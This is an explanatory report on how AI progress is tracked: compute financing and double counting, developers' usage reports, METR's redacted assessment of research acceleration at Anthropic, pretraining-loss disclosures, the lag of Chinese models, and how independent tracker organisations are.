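If a chip maker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer spends the money on the maker's chips, a tracker could record $10 billion of investment and another $10 billion of chip sales. Adding them would give $20 billion, which counts the same money twice.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal that uses debt to fund computing power for Anthropic. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the purpose, which buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, the Google chip supplier that provides the TPUs, guarantees most of the debt but doesn't buy shares in Anthropic.

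The money could appear in three totals:

| Total | Amount from this deal |
|---|---|
| Debt raised for AI | $34.5 billion |
| Sales of AI hardware | about $35 billion |
| Anthropic's compute spending over five years | about $35 billion plus interest, if the lease repays the debt in full |

Adding them would give more than $100 billion for one set of machines. The deal also helps fulfil a $50 billion plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, so a list of commitments would count it again. If Anthropic paid for the lease with money from new shareholders, the same spending would appear under private investment too. Broadcom's guarantee, which could cost it up to $29 billion, wouldn't appear in any of these totals unless Anthropic stopped paying.

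### Epoch AI's data on companies

Epoch AI keeps a database of 11 AI companies, with figures for revenue, funding, staff, users and compute spending. It doesn't draw on private databases, so readers can check the sources. Epoch AI has no formal rules for inclusion, and it leaves out Alibaba because too little information is available. The funding figures include some sales of existing shares, and Epoch AI notes that the company receives nothing from these. Including them in a total of funding rounds would overstate how much a developer can spend.

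Most of the revenue figures are annualised, which means they scale up revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the annualised figure is much higher than its revenue over the past year. If annualised revenue grows at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $10 billion over a year, the company takes in only about $3.9 billion during that year.

In February 2026, Epoch AI used the data to extrapolate revenue. After each company passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. If those rates continued, Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast because such fast growth often slows, but Anthropic's growth sped up. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by the end of May, whereas tenfold yearly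 growth would have brought it to less than $24 billion.

### How long spending on compute can keep growing

The computing power of chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did the year before. Spending on chips therefore has to grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year (2.5 / 1.49). This matches the 70% yearly growth that Epoch AI found in the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

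The five companies' operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, grows only 23% a year. On these trends, capital spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. The date depends on the period used to estimate the trends and varies by company: Oracle's spending had already passed its cash flow by early 2026, while Microsoft's wouldn't until 2028. The companies are still profitable and can borrow or sell shares, as Alphabet did when it raised $85 billion, according to The Decoder. Spending could therefore keep growing after it overtakes cash flow, but that growth would depend more on outside investors.

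So far, those investors seem willing. Epoch AI counts nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. However, lenders asked for 8.5% interest on the part of the TPU loan that Broadcom didn't guarantee, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed part. Some of that gap reflects the order in which lenders are repaid, but the gap also suggests that borrowing would cost more if suppliers stopped sharing the risk.

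In May 2026, Epoch AI put AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year, which is almost 1% of the world economy according to clawdbytes (2026), a summary of the same analysis. If spending grew 1.7-fold a year, it would reach about $5 trillion in three years. For the world's supply of new compute to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year and reach almost $20 trillion in the same time. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, which the company can sustain for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Forecasters who assume similar growth into the 2030s must also assume much cheaper chips or an economy that AI has already made far larger.

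## Usage reports published by AI developers

Only the companies that serve AI models can see what customers do with them. Some of these companies publish statistics on this in usage reports, and the best known come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Usage reports describe the work people choose to give models, unlike benchmarks, which measure what models can do on selected tasks.

### Users, messages, tasks and tokens

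Usage reports can include counts of a product's users, the messages they send, the tasks they bring or the tokens the model processes. According to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, 700 million users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. That is about 26 messages per user a week.

These counts can move in different directions. Anthropic (2026) found that when people wrote a blog post in an ordinary chat with Claude, the median conversation took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. Suppose 100 people each write a post in chat, and later 90 people each write two posts in Claude Code. If an agent uses 50,000 tokens per post and a chat uses 10,000 (both invented figures), the counts would be:

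| | Chat | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Human messages | 1,300 | 180 | −86% |
| Tasks | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| Tokens | 1 million | 9 million | +800% |

Someone who saw only the message count would think that use had collapsed.

The word "task" has no fixed meaning in these reports. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, which Anthropic's Economic Index labels as distinct tasks (Anthropic 2026). OpenAI reports that people who had been using ChatGPT for six months sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up. It also reports that they had tried twice as many distinct tasks, but this count is cumulative and cannot fall.

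### How the Anthropic Economic Index works

The Economic Index began in February 2025 with a study by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI*. Its main analysis had five steps:

1. Anthropic took a random sample of one million conversations from a week in December 2024. They came from free and individual paid accounts, not from business customers.
2. Claude read each conversation and removed those with no connection to any occupation.
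3. Claude matched each remaining conversation to one of nearly 20,000 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The full list was too long for the model to read at once, so Claude chose among 12 broad groups, then among the narrower groups inside that one, and finally among single tasks.
4. The researchers dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts, to protect privacy and reduce noise.
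5. They assigned the conversations to occupations. If three occupations share a task, each got a third of its conversations.

The researchers saw only totals and descriptions of groups, never the conversations themselves.

Claude also labelled how each person worked with it. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the person hands over the whole task or mainly reports back results such as error messages. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the person refines the work with Claude, asks for an explanation or wants their work checked. Automation doesn't necessarily give the model much independence. For example, a request to translate a paragraph counts as automation but leaves the model few decisions.

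In this first study, 57% of conversations involved augmentation and 43% involved automation. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37% of use. About 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and 4% in at least three quarters.

The 36% figure measures how many kinds of work came up in conversations, not how much of that work AI did. A task qualified with as few as 15 conversations in a million, and the people asking didn't need to hold the job. Physical therapists reached the one-quarter mark through tasks such as patient education, and some of those conversations may well have come from patients. The figure had risen to 49% by November 2025, but by then Anthropic was combining all its samples, so an occupation that had qualified once stayed on the list.

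### From chat to agents

In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) traced the split between automation and augmentation on Claude.ai, its consumer product. It restated the first result slightly, because some conversations fit neither category:

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

Businesses that connect to Claude through its programming interface (API) delegate much more. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues) found that automation made up 77% of this traffic in August 2025. The share was still about three quarters in November, but fell sharply in February 2026.

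The newest edition, from June 2026, focuses on what people get from a session and gives no overall split in its main text. The main product was an explanation in 17% of conversations, a document or report in 15%, and guidance in 11%. Building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while an explanation used about a fifth as many.

The June edition also scores how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chats on average. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code than in chats when producing the same kind of output. Claude Code users choose stronger models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its mid-range Sonnet models. A product change may therefore lead people to delegate more, even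 if the model is no more capable.

### ChatGPT and Microsoft's diffusion reports

*What ChatGPT Users Want* describes a 2025 study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, which drew 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. Work-related use fell from about 47% of the total in June 2024 to 27% a year later, according to Gizmodo. The number of work messages would still have risen if total messages grew more than 1.74-fold, and ChatGPT grew much faster than that.

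OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages by purpose. Nearly half of messages were "asking" for information or advice, and 40% were "doing", meaning that the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. The rest were "expressing" views or feelings. These categories don't match Anthropic's automation and augmentation. For example, asking for a draft and then revising it with the model counts as "doing" under OpenAI's scheme but as augmentation under Anthropic's.

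OpenAI has since turned the study into a series called Signals. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the first release used 100,000 conversations and showed the work share still declining through December 2025. The data now run to September 2026. OpenAI leaves out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, and acknowledges that this probably understates business and technical use. In its first-quarter update, OpenAI adds that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Some of the decline in the work share may therefore be work moving to a product that Signals doesn't count. Anthropic saw the same shift, as coding moved from Claude.ai to the API.

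Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate the share of working-age people in each country who use generative AI. Microsoft starts with usage data from its own software, then adjusts for the devices and internet access that those data miss. For the second half of 2025, it put the share at about one in six worldwide and 28% in the United States. In a separate study of 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant, Microsoft researchers distinguished the user's goal from the AI's action. For example, someone who asks how to print a document is trying to operate office equipment, while the AI is giving training. Anthropic's main analysis assigns each conversation a single task, so it can't show this difference.

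Microsoft and Anthropic both found that using AI for schoolwork is more common in poorer countries and personal use in richer ones. The two companies have different customers, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

### How reliable the figures are

AI companies can have very different customers. Only 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's 2025 study were about computer programming, while more than a third of Claude conversations involved computer and mathematical tasks. The first figure counts messages and the second counts conversations, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Neither figure is a good estimate for AI use in general, let alone for the whole economy.

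Chats and business API traffic are hard to compare even within one company. Anthropic can analyse a whole conversation on Claude.ai, but API requests are not linked to earlier ones, so it sees only a single prompt and response. Claude judged 67% of chats and 49% of API records successful. Some of the remaining API records were probably steps in longer jobs that succeeded later.

The classifier also makes mistakes. Handa and colleagues checked two sets of 150 results by hand and found that Claude had chosen an acceptable O\*NET task in 86% of cases and the best label for the type of interaction in 90.7%. With only 150 examples, the second figure could easily be off by five percentage points. The conversations came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, so they may not have been typical.

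Errors that stay the same from one edition to the next would distort the level of automation more than its trend. But Anthropic switched its classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between the August and November 2025 samples, the same period in which augmentation rose by five points. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have led people to collaborate more. It has also found that changing the classifier usually has a modest effect, but a five-point rise is modest too. Running both classifiers on the same conversations would show how much of the rise came from the switch.

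The line between the categories isn't sharp either. In 2025, Handa and colleagues illustrated augmentation with a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then asks to add some metrics. The June 2026 edition illustrates automation with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual. Both users request a piece of writing and then a revision, so a small change in how the classifier reads such requests could move many conversations from one category to the other.

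The timing of a sample also affects the results. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday during the week sampled in February. Anthropic now samples continuously, which also reveals short-lived peaks. Tax questions, for example, were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

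Outsiders can rarely check the usage reports that AI developers publish, and Anthropic acknowledges that these reports often answer the developers' own questions. In early 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations, but the groups received only summaries. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that these summaries can mislead. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even without evidence. For example, when asked about people's attitudes to running, it might infer from a request for books that someone prefers sitting down. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had caused such errors.

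The pilot gave researchers more freedom over the questions, but Anthropic still controlled the data and made the final decision on what to share. It also decides when to publish, and has a commercial interest in how the results look. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index dashboard still listed 26 June as its last update. OpenAI's map for the second quarter of 2026 has a different limitation. It shows changes in each country's rank by messages per person, and a country can rise in rank while its own use falls, if use falls further elsewhere.

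### What counts as adoption

Estimates of how many people or companies have "adopted" AI differ mainly because they count different things. A survey that Handa and colleagues cite found that 39% of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2024, but only about a quarter used it weekly. Microsoft's estimate for the United States is lower, at 28%, even though it covers a period at least ten months later. Use almost certainly didn't fall in between, so the gap must come from differences in method.

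The differences are even larger for companies. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes and, until late 2025, asked whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. In August 2025, just under 10% said yes. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, measures the share of its customers that pay for AI tools, and its figure was above 40%. Ramp's customers include many technology firms, and a company counts if it has a single subscription, but Ramp misses companies whose staff use free accounts. When the Census Bureau changed its question to cover any business function, the share answering yes nearly doubled. A forecaster who combined the old and new answers into one series would mistake the effect of the new wording for a surge in adoption.

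### What forecasters can learn from usage

Usage reports are most helpful for seeing which tasks people already delegate to AI. Sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share of Anthropic's API traffic in the three months to February 2026, which is evidence that businesses find models good enough for some of that work. A benchmark can't provide this evidence, because nobody has to rely on a model's answers to it.

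The reports also roughly indicate how long the delegated tasks are. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person and whether it had succeeded. In the API data from November 2025, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. For Claude.ai, extrapolating the line put the 50% point at about 19 hours. METR's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading Anthropic model at the time, was about two hours.

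The longer figures don't mean that METR underestimated the model, because chat users can correct Claude along the way and both groups choose tasks they expect Claude to complete. Since users choose the tasks, the figures also might not rise when models improve. If people give a better model harder problems, the success rate could stay the same. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, so it is a better basis for extrapolating ability.

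Forecasts of economic effects depend even more on the analyst's choices. Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over a decade, using only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would raise the estimate to about 5 points. Anthropic chose the higher cutoff because it reproduced an earlier result. Allowing for failed tasks lowers the 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2, and assuming that the remaining human tasks slow down the rest of the job lowers it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

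Forecasters need to know how much AI speeds up AI research, but counts of use don't measure this. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This doesn't mean the company got seven times as much done. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so human attention had become the bottleneck. METR is using its part of the pilot to estimate how much time coding agents save. Its early results suggest that newer models save more, but these results rely on Claude's guesses of how long the work would have taken without AI.

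Usage records also end when the user leaves the product. They don't show whether someone used the answer, threw it away or spent an hour fixing it, or whether an employer then needed fewer people. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

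## Unreleased models and non-Western models in the trackers

METR warns that its time horizon chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models, because its staff can test only so many. They tend to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of the risks of autonomous AI. METR also publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, even if the measurement was ready earlier. A model that a developer keeps for internal use therefore never appears on the chart, and a public one may appear late.

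### How far the charts lag behind

METR's list of updates and the release dates in Epoch AI's data show how long METR takes to add a model after its public release. METR published a time horizon for GPT-5 on the day of its release, because OpenAI had given METR early access. METR added Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 13 days after its release. It took 15 days to add Claude Opus 4.6 and 77 days to add Google's Gemini 3 Pro. At a doubling time of four months, the longest time horizon grows by about half in 77 days.

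The wait before release is harder to measure because developers rarely say when a model was ready, but two older cases give a rough idea. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), and released it seven months later. It announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later. At current rates of progress, a gap of four to seven months corresponds to a gain of 5 to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or a time horizon two to three times as long. Today's gap could be shorter if developers are rushing to beat rivals, or longer if they hold models back because of safety concerns or serving costs.

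If the gap is constant, a forecaster can move every point on the chart a few months earlier and keep the slope, but if it is growing, the public trend understates the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models hide an acceleration at Anthropic. He writes that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at the company's Mythos models and otherwise steady progress, but he thinks the scores of internal models rule this out. Adding the most recent of these scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, so it is only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

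### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The 1.9 comes from METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

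METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
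| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two possible reasons the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation.

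METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

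AP (2026) reported the result as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. It did not mention that the result applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link between those tasks and wider usefulness uncertain.

Even if researchers got twice as much done, models might improve less than twice as fast, for example because experiments had to wait for chips. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this single figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, although some of his colleagues disagree.

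His conclusion holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If agents write four lines where a person would have written one, eight times as much code represents only twice as much programming, and programming is only part of research. Anyone with access to the code could check this by comparing samples from both periods, but outsiders know only the total amount of code.

### What METR was allowed to publish

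Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. Under the transparency approach METR set out on 14 October 2026, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

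METR included a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It couldn't discuss key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore see what kind of evidence is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

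An earlier agreement had given Anthropic more control, letting it veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, so their review contained far less that a competitor could use. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but also more information that they can't publish.

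Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this exchange. The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore gives evaluators access similar to an employee's and has them report their reasoning. This is a reasonable way to handle secrets, but the public still has to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's.

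Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make. He may be right, since the redacted evidence influenced METR the most. But METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain, so the evidence could still leave a wide range of answers.

Outside reviewers have caught problems that the public couldn't have seen. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

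The public version of the August risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, and adds that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

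### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI released a different kind of internal data on 22 November 2026. Its post *Perplexity and Intelligence* contains the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model (one that has finished pre-training but not post-training) predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over $T$ tokens is

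$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Unlike benchmark scores, pretraining loss doesn't saturate at a fixed number of correct answers, and the same text can be used to test many generations of models. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, which other people's training data are unlikely to contain, but using that code also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

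From these data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between loss and compute, known as a scaling law, would have suggested a slowdown:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, compute grows fivefold a year, and the removable part of the loss starts at 1, then that part shrinks by about 8% a year. The loss therefore falls by 0.077 in the first year but only 0.056 in the fifth.

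Compute alone is therefore unlikely to explain METR's result. To make the loss fall seven times as fast on the same curve, compute would have to grow each year not by a factor of 5 but by a factor of $5^7$, or about 78,000. Better training methods or data would have to account for most of the change, unless the test became easier. That could happen if the code included text written by OpenAI's agents, because newer models may have learned from similar text.

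On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, they suggested perplexity as the measure. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections.

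Kaplan first objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning comes after the stage that OpenAI measured, and it accounts for much of the progress since 2024. He also argues that the measure is easy to game and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without lowering its base model's loss. These last two objections matter mainly if a law or voluntary commitment limits perplexity, but the first also applies to forecasters, who can't infer a model's ability to do research directly from a fall in loss.

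Loss per token and perplexity are also hard to compare across companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models give a passage the same probability, they have the same total loss, say 200. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens then has a loss per token of 0.8 and a perplexity of 2.2, while one that splits it into 200 tokens has a loss per token of 1.0 and a perplexity of 2.7. The second looks worse, although both predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference, but the companies would still need to test their models on the same text.

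### What outsiders can check

An outsider can repeat METR's calculation from the figures that OpenAI released, but would need access to the company to check whether OpenAI included all its models or whether older models had seen similar code. Anthropic's figures have the same limitation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says more broadly that companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

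Outsiders can still compare data from different sources. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026, Anthropic's internal index has risen faster since October 2025, and the latest public models are above the trend on Epoch AI's ECI. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to release, but neither controls the ECI. The agreement among these sources makes some acceleration more likely. It is much weaker evidence of the size of the acceleration, because the sevenfold change in how fast loss falls and the twofold change in how fast the index rises are in different units.

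### Coverage of Chinese models

METR's chart includes few Chinese models. METR added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models that June, and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. It added no others in its updates through May 2026. By contrast, Chinese developers made 22 of the 58 models from 2026 in the ECI data that Epoch AI used in September.

METR has to run long tasks itself, whereas Epoch AI can combine its own tests with results from elsewhere. METR also gets less help from Chinese companies than from American ones. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of American models, all done in partnership with the developers, and three evaluations of Chinese models, all done without the companies' involvement. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, but no Chinese company.

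Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, but the largest models need a lot of hardware, so METR looks for a company that can run them. The company must run the model correctly and reliably. It must also agree not to keep any data, because METR's private tasks could otherwise leak into the training data of future models. If only the developer offers a model, METR would need the same assurance from the developer.

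### How many months behind

A simple way to estimate the lag from Epoch AI's data is to find when any model first exceeded a Chinese model's ECI score. The table does this for several models that were the best from China when they came out.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First model with a higher score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
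| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

The 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The frontier passed the lower end in December 2025 and the upper end in April 2026, so the lag could be from about three to seven months. Two other calculations give similar results. Epoch AI's trend line reached 157.3 about five months before Kimi K3 came out. Kimi K3 was also 5.1 points behind Claude Fable 5, then the record holder, and at 14 points a year that gap is a little over four months of progress.

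The lags in the table don't establish that China is catching up, because the frontier advances in jumps and a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. GLM-5.1, released a week after Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 1.5 points higher and was less than five months behind, while Qwen 3.6 Plus was almost eight months behind.

Benchmark scores may also understate how far trailing models are behind. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, used 17 benchmarks to compare open (downloadable) models with the best closed ones. The open models were about 4–6 months behind on benchmarks with public data but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or similar material, so the private results are probably more accurate. The comparison covers open models from all countries, but the leading ones are mostly Chinese. If the same difference applied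 to Kimi K3, its lag would be about eight months rather than four.

All these estimates compare public models. American developers also have unreleased models, and Chinese developers presumably do too, so the lag between their best internal models could be longer or shorter than estimated.

The US government compares American and foreign models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber security, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. The ECI gives the same order for that period, with GPT-5 five points ahead of the best Chinese model. The US government wants American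 AI to lead, but because CAISI's results agree with the ECI, it is unlikely that this interest determined which country came out ahead.

### A much larger gap in computing power

China is further behind in data centres than in benchmark scores. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 78,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI explains that China has plenty of electricity, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA and Huawei's best chips do less computing per watt.

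The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months, so Horinger, with a fourteenth of the record, would be about 27 months behind, level with the largest site of mid-2024. This is consistent with the size of the first Colossus when it opened that year.

China can be 27 months behind in hardware but only four to eight months behind in scores. A single Chinese site with 78,000 H100-equivalents, running for three months at 40% utilisation, could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations if its chips worked together as efficiently as NVIDIA's. xAI used as many for Grok 4, and Epoch AI has identified no larger training run. The shortage of chips probably has more effect on the experiments before such a run and on serving customers afterwards. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, use published research and train on the output of stronger models. A forecaster who judged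 them only by the size of their data centres would expect them to be much further behind than they are.

### Trackers in China and elsewhere

Chinese organisations also run trackers. OpenCompass, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, publishes its testing software and ranks models on benchmarks in Chinese and English. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025. The platform tests Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attacks and biology, and tests how well their safeguards work. These trackers can include Chinese-language tests and models that Western trackers skip. They have more difficulty testing American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China.

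The ECI data includes few models from outside the United States and China. France's Mistral is the only developer from elsewhere with a 2026 model on the list. Its Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April, scored 142.5, a level that o1 had passed 16 months earlier. The list's most recent Falcon model, from the United Arab Emirates, dates from May 2024, and the list has no model from Africa, India, Japan or South Korea. Leaving out weaker models doesn't change the frontier trend, which depends only on record holders. The omission matters more to someone who wants to know how well AI works in Thai or Swahili, since most of the benchmarks behind that trend are in English. Regional projects partly fill this gap. AI Singapore's SEA-HELM, for example, tests models in languages including Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian.

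## Who funds the trackers and how independent they are

Readers can take the US government's interests into account when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation compares American and Chinese models, but the interests behind other trackers are less obvious. Most call themselves independent, but a tracker can be independent of AI developers in one way and rely on them in another. METR takes no money from AI developers, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Arena collects its own votes but sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks.

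Readers can check five things separately:

- who pays for the work
- who owns the data or test questions
- who grants access to the models
- who may block or edit a publication
- where staff come from and where they go next

The table scores how much five trackers depend on AI developers in each respect, based mostly on the trackers' own statements. "Unclear" means the tracker publishes too little to judge.

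| Tracker | Money | Data | Access | Publication | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Some: paid projects for four developers | Some: OpenAI owns the core FrontierMath problems | Low: mostly tests public models | Low: requires editorial independence | Some: staff have left to found AI companies |
| METR | Low: no cash, but free tokens | Low: has its own tasks | High for unreleased models | Some: developers can redact | Some: founder came from OpenAI |
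| Stanford AI Index | Some: Google and OpenAI are sponsors | Some: suppliers include Microsoft's GitHub and LinkedIn | Low: mostly reuses existing results | Unclear | High: 4 of 18 steering committee members have posts at AI developers |
| Artificial Analysis | Unclear: sells services across the industry | Low: runs its own tests | Unclear | Unclear | Low: founders were consultants |
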